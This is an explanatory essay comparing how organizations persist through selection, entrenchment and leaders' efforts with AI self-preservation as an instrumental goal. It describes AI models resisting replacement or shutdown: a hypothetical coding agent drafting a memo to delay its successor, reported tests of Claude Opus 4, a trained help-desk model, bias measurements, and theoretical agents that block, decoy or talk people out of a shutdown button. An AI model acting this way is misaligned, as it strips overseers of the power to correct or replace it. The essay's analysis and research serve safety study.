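# Survival through selection versus survival as an instrumental goal in organizations and AI

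## Three ways an organization or an AI system can come to last

Organizations often outlive their original purpose, and some artificial intelligence (AI) systems act to avoid shutdown. Both are cases of persistence, which means continuing to exist, whatever the cause. That cause is hard to identify. An agency may last because its director fought for it, because it happened to survive when other agencies closed, or because closing it would now hurt too many people. Software may last for the same reasons.

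*Organizational Demography* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017), a survey of research on how public bodies begin and end, traces the Port Authority of New York to a conflict between two states over railroad freight rates. It started as a badly underfunded attempt at economic cooperation across the Hudson River. Nobody today would found an organization to settle that dispute over freight rates. The Port Authority went on to build bridges and tunnels and to develop the harbor, airports, and bus and truck terminals.

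Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that writes and repairs software, is working through a list of bugs when it learns that a newer model will take over the job on Friday. It stops fixing bugs and drafts a memo to the engineers, arguing that the switch should wait because it knows the code and a handover is risky. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* describes similar behavior by one of the company's models, Claude Opus 4, which argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement in fictional test scenarios.

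### Where a coding agent comes from

Such an agent has a model at its center, which *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) defines as a set of parameters. These parameters, also called weights, are a very long list of numbers that determine how the model turns input text into output text. They have effects only when a computer runs them, and each separate run, with its own conversation, is an instance.

Developers set a model's weights by training. In pretraining, the model predicts what comes next at each point in an enormous quantity of text, mostly human writing. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make those predictions slightly better. The result is a general predictor of text, equally able to continue a recipe or a science-fiction story in which a computer pleads for its life. Further training narrows this predictor. According to *The Artificial Self*, an essay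 on how AI systems model themselves, the later model essentially predicts how one specific persona would respond, though the narrowing is never quite complete.

For a coding agent, much of this later training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as fixing a faulty program, and receives a score called the reward. Each complete attempt is an episode. In a simplified example from *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, the reward is the number of automatic tests the code passes plus a score from a second model that grades the work. The algorithm then changes the weights so that whatever computations led to high-scoring actions have more influence on later behavior. After many episodes, the developers deploy the model, which means they put it to real use. It works as an agent when it runs in a loop with tools such as a file editor, taking a step,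 reading the result and taking another.

A developer doesn't have to write "stay running" anywhere in this procedure. So if the agent still drafts its memo, something other than that instruction must explain why.

### Reasoning, selection and entrenchment

*Reasoned self-preservation* is acting to survive in order to reach some further goal. Philosophers call survival an instrumental goal in this case, as opposed to a final goal, which an agent wants for its own sake. Reasoned self-preservation requires predicting the ending, recognizing how it would harm the further goal, and finding an action that makes the ending less likely. A director who thinks "if we close, nobody will build the tunnel" and calls a senator is one example, and a director who calls to protect a pension is another. In the coding agent, the equivalent would be a computation that leads from "I stop on Friday" to "the bugs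 stay unfixed" to writing the memo.

An organization or AI system can last because of its creators' foresight rather than its own. Politicians who create an agency can expect opponents to attack it later, perhaps long after its creators have retired. Kuipers and colleagues describe how these politicians "hardwire" the agency against attack by establishing it through formal law instead of decree, placing it at arm's length from the ministries, and putting a board in charge instead of a single administrator.

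*Selection* is a change in what a population contains because some variants last or spread more than others. It requires variation and unequal survival, and it requires no foresight at all. Suppose a government creates a hundred agencies, fifty by law and fifty by decree. Suppose also (these numbers are made up) that 1% of the surviving agencies founded by law close each year, against 3% of those founded by decree. Such a yearly chance of ending, for an organization that has lasted until then, is its termination hazard. After fifty years the expected numbers are:

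- founded by law: 50 × 0.99^50, or about 30
- founded by decree: 50 × 0.97^50, or about 11

The share of agencies founded by law has risen from half to nearly three-quarters, although no agency changed its legal basis and no one had to intend the increase. Someone who looked only at the forty-one surviving agencies could easily conclude, wrongly, that this government had always preferred to found agencies by law.

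*Entrenchment* happens when something becomes harder to remove because laws, habits, investments or people have come to depend on it. It does not require a population of rivals, and the entrenched thing may be entirely passive. An agency with a listless staff becomes hard to close once enough commuters use its tunnels. Something similar can happen to an AI model. Anthropic retires old models because the cost and complexity of keeping them available grow roughly in line with their number, but it lists among the drawbacks the loss to users who value a specific model even when newer ones are more capable.

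These mechanisms are easy to define but easy to confuse in practice, because the arguments for keeping an organization or AI system are much the same whichever mechanism is at work. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model, on example answers, to treat its own continued operation as worth preserving. They then used it as a university help-desk assistant during an account migration. Although the user repeatedly asked for a short incident note and not a pitch, the model recommended keeping itself available through the migration, citing the troubleshooting context it had accumulated and the risks of a transition.

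The researchers know where this behavior came from because they put it in the model. Without that background, the recommendation reads as an argument from entrenchment by a system that seems to be reasoning about its survival. The wording of the recommendation cannot show whether the model also reached it by reasoning from a goal.

### Sober's classroom

The philosopher Elliott Sober supplied the standard example for thinking about whether an explanation by selection displaces an explanation by reasoning. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), a book on evolutionary theory, he imagines a classroom that admits only children who read at a third-grade level. Every child in the room reads at that level because the admission test kept the others out.

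The admission test doesn't explain why any one child, say Ana, reads at that level. It taught her nothing, and without it she would read just as well, but in a class with a wider range of reading levels. Her parents, her teachers and the many evenings she spent reading explain her level. Sober calls the explanation by admission variational and the explanation by a child's own history developmental.

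The same split applies to agencies. Perhaps so many old agencies are good at defending themselves because those that were bad at it no longer exist. A particular agency may be good at it because a director saw trouble coming and hired excellent lawyers. Both explanations can be true. The director's foresight may be the kind of difference on which selection acts, so that the developmental story of one agency becomes part of the variational story of them all. Whether the explanation is selection or reasoning depends on what needs explaining, one agency's skill at defending itself or how common that skill is among old agencies.

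Organization theorists reached a similar compromise by a different route. *Central Perspectives and Debates in Organization Theory* (Astley and Van de Ven, 1983) contrasts a natural-selection view, in which managers are inactive and organizations either happen to fit their surroundings or fail, with a strategic-choice view, in which managers are proactive and can change the surroundings by negotiation. The paper holds that such views can describe the same organization quite differently without invalidating each other. This is right up to a point, but the views do compete over whether a particular agency would have closed under a lazier director. If it would have stayed open anyway, the director's efforts did not save it, however shrewd they were.

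Karen Neander objected in 1995 that natural selection, unlike an admission test, is cumulative, because each round changes which variants are common and therefore which new variants are likely to arise. On this view, past selection does help explain why a particular creature has its traits, since that combination would probably never have arisen without the earlier rounds.

Sober answered that if selection had favored a different trait, this very organism would not have had that trait; it would have been just as it is, or would never have existed. Birch (2012), in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, attacks the test behind that answer, on which a cause is relevant only if changing it alone would have brought about the alternative. The test gives the wrong result when, for example, leaves block the railway line in London and the train drivers are on strike in Paris. Clearing the leaves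 alone would not get a traveler to Paris, and neither would ending the strike alone, so the test implies that neither obstacle helps to explain why the traveler is stuck in London.

Birch's biological example has the same structure. A dark moth has dark parents and lives where pale moths die before breeding. Because pale parents could not have produced the moth, the test would imply that its parents' genes are irrelevant to its color. Birch concludes that selection can be relevant to the traits of individuals.

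How much of this carries over depends on what is being selected. A set of agencies that a government founds and then reduces by closing some is very like the classroom, because each agency starts with its charter and the closures change only which agencies remain. If founders of new agencies copy the survivors' charters and improve on them, Neander's point begins to apply.

Reinforcement learning differs even more from the classroom example because it repeatedly alters one model instead of choosing among finished ones. Each change builds on the last, and selection acts on computations inside the model, strengthening some and weakening others. We can therefore explain why a particular model behaves as it does by saying that training strengthened the computations that produce the behavior. One of those computations might itself be reasoning about survival, in which case an explanation of that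 model should include both selection and reasoning.

### What counts as the survivor

An organization's name, legal entity, staff and function can end at different times, so it is not always clear whether the organization has lasted.

Kuipers and colleagues sort researchers who study public agencies into two camps that disagree about when an organization ends. Researchers who study political control treat most structural changes as the end of one organization and the start of another. Even a new name can count, so when the Dutch government renamed its Air Traffic Security as Air Traffic Control Netherlands in 1998, a researcher could record the end of the previous form. Researchers who study institutional legacy hold that an organization dies only when it no longer exists in any form, and they treat any lesser change as adaptation. The Tennessee Valley Authority, for example, began with work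 on flooding, soil erosion and hydroelectric power, and fifty years later it was a nuclear power producer. The two camps can agree on that history, but the legacy camp would count one organization where the political control camp would count several.

The Port Authority is therefore a striking case of persistence as a legal body, but its original function has hardly persisted. The reverse happens when a government abolishes an agency and transfers its work and staff to a new one. Staff who care about their jobs may welcome a merger that staff who care about the institution would strongly oppose.

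The parts of an AI system can last or end separately even more readily than those of an organization. *The Artificial Self* lists six things that "the AI" might refer to, including the weights, a single conversation, the character that shows in the model's behavior, and the lineage of successive models. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives a real example. The company retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to paying subscribers, and to others on request. In an interview before its retirement, the model expressed hope that its "spark" would endure in future models, which concerns its dispositions rather than any particular file. Its running processes had always ended when a computer finished its work on a conversation. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least the lifetime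 of the company, so the survival of those files now depends on the survival of an organization.

Even counting AI actors is difficult. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) imagines a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection and brings in models from other companies, some of which no longer exist when the FBI comes to ask about it. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reviews the philosopher David Chalmers's options for what counts as the individual. Chalmers rejects the model itself, partly because one model behaves so differently in different contexts. He looks instead to the conversation, or to a thread that continues when one model takes over a conversation from another. *The Pando Problem* criticizes talk of an AI "preserving itself" for skipping over these questions and borrowing its idea of an individual from human beings.

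What counts as the system matters particularly for reasoned self-preservation, because a system that plans to survive needs some idea of what it is trying to preserve. *The Artificial Self* points out that a system that identifies with its weights might try to stop anyone from changing them. One that identifies with a character might accept new weights and try to get its conversations into the next model's training data.

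Some evidence suggests that the framing affects behavior. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, gave models the same upgrade decision twice, once in the role of the installed system and once in the role of its proposed replacement. They counted how often a model favored whichever system it was playing. For one version of Qwen3-30B, the rate was 76.6%. It fell to 67.9% when the prompt described the newcomer as a fine-tuned (further trained) version of the old model, and rose to 81.4% when the prompt mentioned a competitor. Migliarini and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that models resist a break in identity. But a retrained version of the same model is also likely to be cheaper and safer to switch to, and a model with no notion of self could take that into account.

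## Staff and leaders who work to keep their organization alive

In May 2010 a coalition government took office in Britain and set out to cut the number of quangos, public bodies that work at arm's length from ministers. Within five months it had reviewed all 264 types of quango and proposed abolishing, merging or otherwise reforming 165 of them. People at the Equality and Human Rights Commission had expected something like this. *Opening the Black Box of Administrative Reform* (Dommett and Skelcher, 2014) quotes an interviewee there who described a plan to get the commission into better shape, give its work a clearer focus and create "a sort of wall of noise" to show that it was doing things.

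Staff and leaders who work to keep their organization alive are practicing reasoned self-preservation. An employee who hears that her office will close may look for another job unless the office's survival gets her something she wants, such as her salary, her status or the chance to go on with the work. Even if she defends the office, it may survive for other reasons. The commission survived, though the government set about reforming it. But ministers knew that European law limited what they could do to it, so defending it may have made little difference.

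### What officials stand to lose

In *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964), the American economist Anthony Downs assumes that officials, like everyone else, act in their own interest at least part of the time. He defines a bureau as a large organization that doesn't sell most of its output in a market and whose mostly full-time staff depend on it for most of their income. His examples include the Roman Catholic Church, the State Department and the Port Authority of New York. Because a bureau has no profits to show, outsiders can always question whether it is worth the money.

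Downs developed the theory at book length in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). *Does organizational adaptation really matter?* (Boin, Kofman and colleagues, 2016) quotes its central claim about survival, that a bureau lasts only while it can keep showing that its services are worthwhile to some group with enough influence over resources to keep it alive. If that group is losing interest, officials must take on more viable functions before it is too late.

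Downs classifies officials by what they want. Climbers want more power, income and prestige, while conservers want to keep what they have. Zealots are loyal to a narrow policy, advocates to an organization or a broad set of policies, and statesmen to society as a whole, though all three enjoy power too. If their organization is threatened with closure, a climber with a good offer elsewhere is likely to leave, and a zealot may be content if another bureau adopts the policy. Conservers and advocates have the most reason to stay and fight the closure.

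Downs also expects officials in an aging bureau to care less about performing its functions well and more about maintaining its structure. Half a century earlier, the sociologist Robert Michels described how this can happen in *Political Parties* (1911), which draws heavily on the German Social Democrats. A party that wants to overthrow the existing order has to organize, and a large organization needs full-time officials to run its offices, newspapers and funds. These officials come to depend on the party for their living and their position. They grow cautious because they could lose both if the party made a bold move against the state, and the party becomes an end in itself rather than a means to revolution.

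Michels's officials can sincerely believe that protecting the party protects the cause, and for a while they may be right. The party's survival has become a final goal for them only if they would still choose it when it no longer helps the cause.

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman emphasized that leaders and staff actively work to keep their agencies going, and that they have strong reasons to do so, many ways of doing it and long practice. For example, they can rally the clients they serve or build support among the legislators who oversee them. They can also change what the agency does. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, credit Kaufman with the hypothesis that survival depends on adaptability.

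If officials' interests help keep agencies open, changing those interests should make closure easier. In *A theory of termination in the policy process*, DeLeon (1977) proposed doing this by giving agencies enough internal incentive to evaluate their own programs and end the deficient ones.

Even strongly motivated staff and leaders can fail to save their organization. The United States Bureau of Mines had survived radical change in its industry and the creation of a rival agency in 1973. In 1995, as Boin and colleagues recount, a new Republican majority in Congress denied the bureau its funding and dismantled it within three months. More than 1,200 people lost their jobs, which most of them had presumably wanted to keep.

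### The March of Dimes after the polio vaccine

President Franklin Roosevelt, whom polio had left unable to walk unaided, founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938. It became known as the March of Dimes, after its campaign for small donations. Basil O'Connor, a close associate of Roosevelt, was its president for more than three decades. By the 1950s, volunteers ran almost all of its 3,100 local chapters, which raised money and helped patients. In 1952, the worst year of the epidemic, the United States had nearly 58,000 polio cases, according to Time.

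The foundation also paid for research, including Jonas Salk's work on a vaccine. About 1.8 million schoolchildren took part in a 1954 trial, and on April 12, 1955, researchers announced that the vaccine worked. New cases fell below 1,000 a year by 1962. Arizona State University's *The March of Dimes Foundation* reports that, as a result, donations for polio shrank and the polio chapters ran short of money. In Downs's terms, the supporters who kept the organization alive were losing their reason to give.

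Baghdady and Maddock (2008), in *Marching to a Different Mission*, present the choice as closing or finding a new agenda. O'Connor was already thinking about a new agenda on the day of the announcement. In an oral history at Columbia University, the health campaigner Mary Lasker recalled that when reporters asked him what the foundation would do next, he called mental health the country's greatest problem and said the foundation was considering it. Lasker urged him to take it up, but he chose arthritis and birth defects instead, and she never learned why.

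On July 22, 1958, O'Connor announced the new mission at a press conference in New York. The charity's own history, published by the March of Dimes in 2010, describes this mission simply as the prevention of birth defects, but its work was broader. In *A peripatetic pediatrician's journey into pediatric rheumatology*, a doctor named Brewer recalls meeting O'Connor in 1959, after which the foundation approved treatment centers for children with arthritis. According to Baghdady and Maddock, the foundation lost donations, volunteers and public support because of the broader mission, and recovered only after narrowing its work to birth defects. It later took on premature birth as well, and it still exists.

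The sociologist David Sills studied the foundation's volunteers while its future was still undecided, and published *The Volunteers* in 1957. e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* describes the problem as what happens to volunteers' energy and devotion once they have done their job. Sills distinguished Michels's displacement of goals, in which people neglect the original aim for the sake of the organization, from a succession of goals, in which they achieve one aim and take up another. The foundation fits succession better, because O'Connor had helped it achieve its aim against polio even though that left it without work.

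O'Connor and his colleagues appear to have deliberated about what came next. The March of Dimes history reports that by 1958 he had been preparing the move for five years, which would mean that he began before the vaccine trial. It also mentions careful study and rigorous opinion polls. Such planning requires someone to see that the old mission will end, but this account comes from the charity's own archives, was written half a century later, and celebrates O'Connor.

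Lasker's recollection is more revealing because O'Connor considered mental health, arthritis and birth defects for the same organization, though they have little in common as medical problems. He seems to have decided that the foundation would continue before deciding what it would do. He may have valued the foundation for its own sake. But a national network of experienced fundraisers is rare and useful, and someone who cared only about public health might also have kept it together while looking for its best use. The opinion polls fit either motive, since a health campaign needs public support as much as an organization does.

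### How British agencies answered the threat of abolition

From 2010 to 2013, Dommett and Skelcher followed twelve of the bodies on the British government's list and conducted 70 interviews, 23 of them with chairs and chief executives. Before responding, the boards weighed what it was proper for a public body to do, how much outside support they had, how early they had learned of the plan, and how committed the minister was to it.

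Most felt that they had no right to campaign against an elected government. One interviewee objected to the idea of a public body spending public money to fight public money. In private some pushed hard. Officials at Consumer Focus, a consumer watchdog, offered to give up the work that general taxation paid for while making a special case for the technical work that a levy funded. Six of the cases show how differently the responses turned out:

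| Body | Outside support | What its leaders did | Position in March 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youth Justice Board | Strong, and built up by the board | Cooperated in public, worked with allies in the House of Lords | Kept |
| Security Industry Authority | Strong; the industry had lobbied for its creation | Cooperated, but argued against the plan and prompted industry groups to speak up | Kept |
| Chief Coroner | Strong | Nothing, as nobody held the post | Kept |
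| Human Tissue Authority | Partial, growing as details emerged | Cooperated while trying to keep its functions together | Transfer plan dropped, merger under review |
| UK Film Council | Strong, and unprompted | Objected, then helped with the transfer | Closed |
| Museums, Libraries and Archives Council | Weak | Chose not to campaign | Closed |

Outside support mattered, since all three bodies that escaped abolition outright had plenty of it. The Film Council had it too, but the government had called its closure non-negotiable from the start. Dommett and Skelcher chose the twelve cases to cover different kinds of proposal and response, so the proportions are weak evidence about quangos in general.

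The office of Chief Coroner survived even though nobody held it. Members of Parliament, peers and pressure groups who wanted a chief coroner defended it, so the planning for its survival came entirely from outside the office.

### Self-interest, the mission and the group

Members who fight to keep an organization alive may be serving themselves or its mission. If someone offers to close the organization and move its work elsewhere, a member who cares about the work can accept this if the new home is good enough, but one who cares about her position in the organization probably can't.

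Many of the British boards faced this choice, and they mostly defended the work. The museums council's leaders concentrated on moving its worthwhile capabilities to other bodies. The chair of the Administrative Justice and Tribunals Council, which monitored the fairness of tribunals, argued for independent oversight without insisting that his own council provide it. The government adopted some of his principles for a successor forum. Dommett (2015), in *Finally recognising the value of quangos?*, calls the overall result "bureau-shuffling", because the government cut the number of bodies but ended relatively few functions.

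Loyalty to a mission can lead officials to turn down power. According to the blogger davekasten's review of James Q. Wilson's *Bureaucracy*, Wilson thinks an agency's culture may be strong enough that its members fight the offer of a new task that conflicts with their existing one. Officials who wanted only a larger and safer agency would have less reason to refuse.

However, the British evidence about motives is weakened by its reliance largely on people's descriptions of their own motives. Chairs of public bodies also typically have established reputations and don't depend on the fees. Self-interest probably matters more to employees who depend on their salaries, but these interviews provide much less evidence about them.

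The reasoning might also belong to the organization itself. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can be an agent in its own right if it forms beliefs and goals and acts on them fairly consistently. Such a group needs no mind beyond those of its members, but its conclusions can differ from theirs.

Suppose a charity was founded to fight a disease that has since disappeared. Its three board members agree that it should continue only if another worthwhile cause exists and the charity is able to serve it. Ann believes both conditions are met. Ben believes there is a worthwhile cause but thinks the charity is unsuited to it, while Carla thinks the charity is capable but sees no worthwhile cause. If they vote directly on whether to continue, the charity closes by two votes to one. If they vote on each condition separately and follow the result,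 both conditions pass by two to one and the charity continues.

In that second procedure the charity survives through reasoning that only Ann accepts, so what most members wanted can't explain the outcome. The March of Dimes doesn't need this kind of explanation, because O'Connor's own plans account for much of what happened. The Forestry Commission may be a better example. Someone there told Dommett and Skelcher that the commission had spent twenty years becoming more responsive to the public, a policy that many people probably had a part in. When ministers threatened reform, the public protested without prompting from the commission. But the commission may have been trying only to serve the public better, with protection as a side effect.

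### Whether leaders can steer

In 1977, the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman doubted that leaders know enough, and control enough, to affect whether their organization lasts. Explanations based on leaders' foresight require both. As Boin and colleagues explain in their 2016 article, leaders have far from full information about their organization or its surroundings. Their proposals for change provoke resistance, which can be so damaging in the short run that they give up. By the time they do carry out a proposal, circumstances may have changed.

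Downs's own theory supports part of this objection. In it, subordinates distort the information they send upward, so leaders of a tall hierarchy see an overly optimistic picture that reflects their own preconceptions. Subordinates also bend the orders they receive to suit themselves. In *The Administrative Behavior of Federal Bureau Chiefs*, Kaufman observed that most people take the chiefs' power for granted, although few researchers had studied what chiefs do all day. He spent a year watching six of them.

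O'Connor's first attempt at a new mission drove supporters away, even though he had years to prepare, a national organization and opinion polls. But he and his colleagues could see donations falling and try something narrower. Leaders who cannot predict what will work may still notice what is failing, provided their organization has enough money to survive the mistake.

Defeating a plan for abolition can also require much less knowledge than redesigning an organization. The defenders have to change only one decision, and they may know far more about the matter than the people making it. Six weeks after the British government announced the reform of one body, civil servants asked that body to report on the implications. When the Security Industry Authority faced abolition, ministry officials had not fully grasped that the security industry had pressed for regulation and valued it. The industry's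 protests and the technical difficulties of deregulation were enough to reverse the plan.

Even so, it is hard to tell how much the authority's leaders contributed, because an industry that had lobbied for a regulator might have protested without prompting. The Youth Justice Board offers better evidence of foresight, because its leaders had built relationships with police chiefs, magistrates and children's charities before the threat arrived. One interviewee directly credited these relationships with changing the government's mind. However, Dommett and Skelcher acknowledge that lobbying by others, consultation or further technical analysis can also change such proposals, and there is no way to test whether the government would have changed its mind without these relationships.

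## AI systems that reason that shutdown would defeat their goal

The leaders of Britain's Youth Justice Board could defend it because they wanted it to continue, foresaw possible trouble and knew people who could help. An AI system that protects itself to achieve a goal must meet much the same conditions. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It can't play while it is off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016), he reports that his nine-year-old nephew understands this easily, but that some people at his lectures have stood up, red in the face, to object.

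The nephew has the logic right. What people can reasonably dispute is how many AI systems are like the robot.

### The premises of the argument

Omohundro's paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) attributes several "drives" to sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, meaning tendencies that are present unless designers explicitly counteract them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). He argues that a few instrumental goals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These instrumental goals include self-preservation and acquiring resources. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and people can pursue an instrumental goal without one, as when they file tax returns to stay out of trouble.

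Applied to shutdown, the argument has five premises:

1. The system has a goal that it has not yet reached.
2. Success is more likely if the system keeps running.
3. The system knows this.
4. It can do something to make shutdown less likely.
5. Nothing else that it values outweighs the gain.

If all five are true, a system that acts on its goals will resist shutdown.

Omohundro uses an argument from economics to explain why an AI system would have a stable goal. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up better off. Omohundro argues in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that a system able to rewrite itself would remove such inconsistencies and come to act as if it were maximizing a single measure of success. Bostrom is more cautious, pointing out that an agent that never expects to meet anyone ready to exploit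 its inconsistencies has little reason to make the effort to remove them all.

The premise that success depends on the system's own survival also does not always hold. Software can make exact copies of itself, so Bostrom thinks a system may have little reason to preserve a particular copy. Preserving the goal matters more, because a future system with a different goal would no longer work toward the present one. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives an extreme case, in which the weaker of two AIs with the same goal destroys itself so that the stronger can take over. The argument therefore implies that a system will protect itself only where it expects nobody else to pursue its goal as effectively.

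Many existing programs lack the knowledge and ability to resist shutdown. In *The shutdown problem*, Elliott Thornley (2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing AI from Google DeepMind. MuZero doesn't know that people can shut it down and couldn't stop them if it did, so its goals don't affect whether it shuts down. A coding agent that reads its operators' messages and edits files on their computers may have both the knowledge and the ability. Chin (2026) explains in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* that researchers have used such agents to test what was for years a thought experiment, though they disagree about how to interpret the results.

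### A worked example

Suppose that the coding agent from the start of the report is halfway through its list of bugs when the engineers decide to shut it down. Let *q* be the chance that the whole list gets done if the agent resists, and *p* the chance if it complies. Let *c* be the weight it gives to obeying, on a scale where finishing the list is worth 1. Resisting is then worth *q* − *c* and complying is worth *p*, so the agent resists when

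*q* − *p* > *c*.

With *q* at 0.9, *p* at 0.3 and *c* at 0.2, the gain from resisting is 0.6 and the agent resists. Small changes to the story reverse the result, as the table shows. (All the numbers are made up.)

| Situation | *q* | *p* | *q* − *p* | *c* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The work is unfinished and may lapse | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Resists |
| A better successor will take over | 0.9 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0 | Complies |
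| The work is already finished | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Complies |
| Resistance works only a quarter of the time | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.2 | Complies |

The agent complies with shutdown when a better successor is waiting or its work is finished, even though it places no value on obedience. In the last row, the agent has a one-in-four chance of getting 0.9 and otherwise gets 0.3, for an average of 0.45.

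An agent can doubt whether it has already finished. Bostrom imagines one whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it might keep counting and testing them indefinitely, because each check makes success slightly more certain. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that it has finished and could raise this to 99.9% by resisting shutdown and checking again. The gain from resisting is 0.009, so the agent would resist if *c* were exactly zero but comply if *c* were as small as 0.01.

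Designers can intervene by changing the variables in the inequality. Chin lists common proposals, including a shutdown mechanism that doesn't depend on the agent's agreement, which lowers *q*. Designers can also avoid tasks that an agent can finish only by resisting human supervision, which raises *p*. Training the agent to obey is an attempt to raise *c*.

### Thornley's shutdown theorem

The example assumes an agent that weighs probabilities and values as a gambler would. Thornley, a philosopher, proves a similar result for a wider class of agents. He imagines a shutdown button that people may or may not press. The agent can leave it alone, try to prevent the press, or try to cause it. These actions change only the chance of a press and cost the agent nothing. He then makes six assumptions:

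- The agent's preference between two prospects stays the same whatever other options it has.
- It thinks at least one step ahead, and judges an action by what it expects to do or get next.
- It doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button.
- If it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind a shift of probability from one to the other.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
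- If it prefers one prospect to another, it prefers a higher chance of getting the one it prefers.

These imply that an agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it would rather keep running, and to cause it if it would rather stop. Because the agent is indifferent to tampering itself, the three actions differ for it only in how likely they make shutdown, so it picks the one that makes its preferred outcome most likely. Suppose an agent wants to maximize the number of facts it expects to discover. It expects to discover ten if it keeps running and four if it stops, and preventing the press cuts the chance of shutdown from 50% to 10%. The agent then expects seven facts if it leaves the button alone and 9.4 if it prevents the press.

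The theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but Thornley doubts that a useful agent can easily be that neutral. For example, a fact-finding agent that prefers more facts to fewer might compare short and long runs that each yield zero to five facts, which gives 36 pairs of one short and one long run. If the agent can rank every pair or count it as an exact tie, each short run can tie with at most one long run, so at most six pairs are ties. In the other 30 or more, the agent prefers one length of run to the other and so has a reason to influence the button.

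Requiring an agent to sacrifice progress on its goal in order to tamper with shutdown doesn't help much either. An agent patient enough to give up finding 50 facts now so that it can find 101 at the next step would also give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that threatened the 101. More patient agents would sacrifice more, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

Thornley intends this as a guide for designers, who must violate at least one of the assumptions to get an agent that leaves the button alone. The obvious approach is to train the agent to dislike tampering, which amounts to raising *c*. He worries that the agent would learn to avoid only the kinds of tampering its trainers thought of. An agent that never blocks the button might still build a decoy or persuade people not to press the real one. The dislike might also be too weak to deter the agent when it finds an unusually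 good opportunity.

In an online essay also called *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proposes instead to train agents that have no preference between runs of different lengths but still prefer better results among runs of the same length. Such an agent chooses at random between a short run and a long one, so it has no reason to try to secure the long one. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents of this kind to collect coins in simple grid worlds, and the agents scored close to the maximum on both coin collecting and neutrality between run lengths.

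The coin score compares an agent only with the best it could do in a run of the same length. David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this leaves out a real loss. A neutral agent often won't press a button that extends the run from two steps to five, however many more coins it could collect in the longer run. This is a fair objection about usefulness, but it matters less if people can extend the run themselves when they want more coins.

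### Agents that care about more than one thing

Thorstad mainly objects to the step from "survival would help with this goal" to "this agent will probably pursue survival". An agent may have many goals, and some of them, such as respecting what people want, may count against survival. Survival would help the coding agent fix bugs, but that doesn't show that it would serve the agent's goals as a whole. To justify the step, defenders of the argument have to say which goals AI systems will have and how the systems will weigh them.

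Thorstad also thinks that Thornley's theorem doesn't account for how a request can change an agent's preferences. His dog likes to pick things up on walks and would eat them if left to himself, but he drops them when told to. The dog prefers eating them to not eating them, but once told to drop them, he prefers obeying to disobeying. Similarly, an AI system might prefer running to stopping until someone asks it to stop.

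A request can also change the agent's beliefs, since people rarely make an emphatic one for no reason. Suppose it persuades the coding agent that there is a one-in-ten chance that carrying on would do damage ten times as bad as the finished list is good. The expected damage is 1, so resisting is worth 0.9 − 1, or −0.1, even before subtracting *c*. Complying is still worth 0.3, so the agent complies, provided it regards the damage as bad.

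Thornley and Thorstad disagree mainly about that proviso. Thornley can answer that nobody knows how to make an AI system care reliably about what people want, and that the problem arises because alignment (making systems that do what people want) may be hard. Thorstad accepts that AI systems won't always do what people want. He compares this to his dog, which is often disobedient but won't eat him, and thinks such failures are far less extreme than ignoring an urgent warning of catastrophe.

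Thorstad disputes the claim that it would be hard to shut down a system whose actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. His argument is strongest in that case, because a catastrophe would also ruin most of the goals an agent might have. It is less reassuring about a coding agent that quietly delays its replacement by a week. That agent would only have to weigh a slight concern for obedience against a modest gain, and the engineers' request might contain no warning.

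### What an agent with random goals would do

If nobody knows what an advanced AI system will want, a prediction about its behavior should perhaps hold for goals in general. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2025), J. Dmitri Gallow tests the argument by imagining a superintelligent agent called Sia, drawing its desires at random from all possible desires, and asking what it would be rational for Sia to do.

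Gallow begins with a gap much like the one that bothers Thorstad. Being a billionaire would help him get many things he wants, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because trying would require more sacrifice than he is willing to make and would probably fail. Whether Sia will pursue survival likewise depends on what the pursuit would require, how likely it is to work and what else Sia could do.

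He then proves that in any single decision, random desires are equally likely to favor either of two options. Sia is therefore as likely to prefer an option that keeps it running as one that doesn't. With three options, Sia has at least a 25% chance of choosing each one.

The result differs when decisions come in a series, because an agent with random desires tends to keep its choices open. Suppose that Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for one of nine others. If each prize is equally likely to be Sia's favorite, today's will be the favorite only one time in ten, so Sia will usually wait. Shutdown also ends the series, so this seems to support Bostrom, but Gallow shows that keeping choices open can also mean risking survival. If Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette that leads to further choices if it survives, it will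 probably play roulette. Gallow does find a bias toward preserving desires in many decisions, which fits Bostrom's view that an agent cares more about its goal than about any particular copy of itself.

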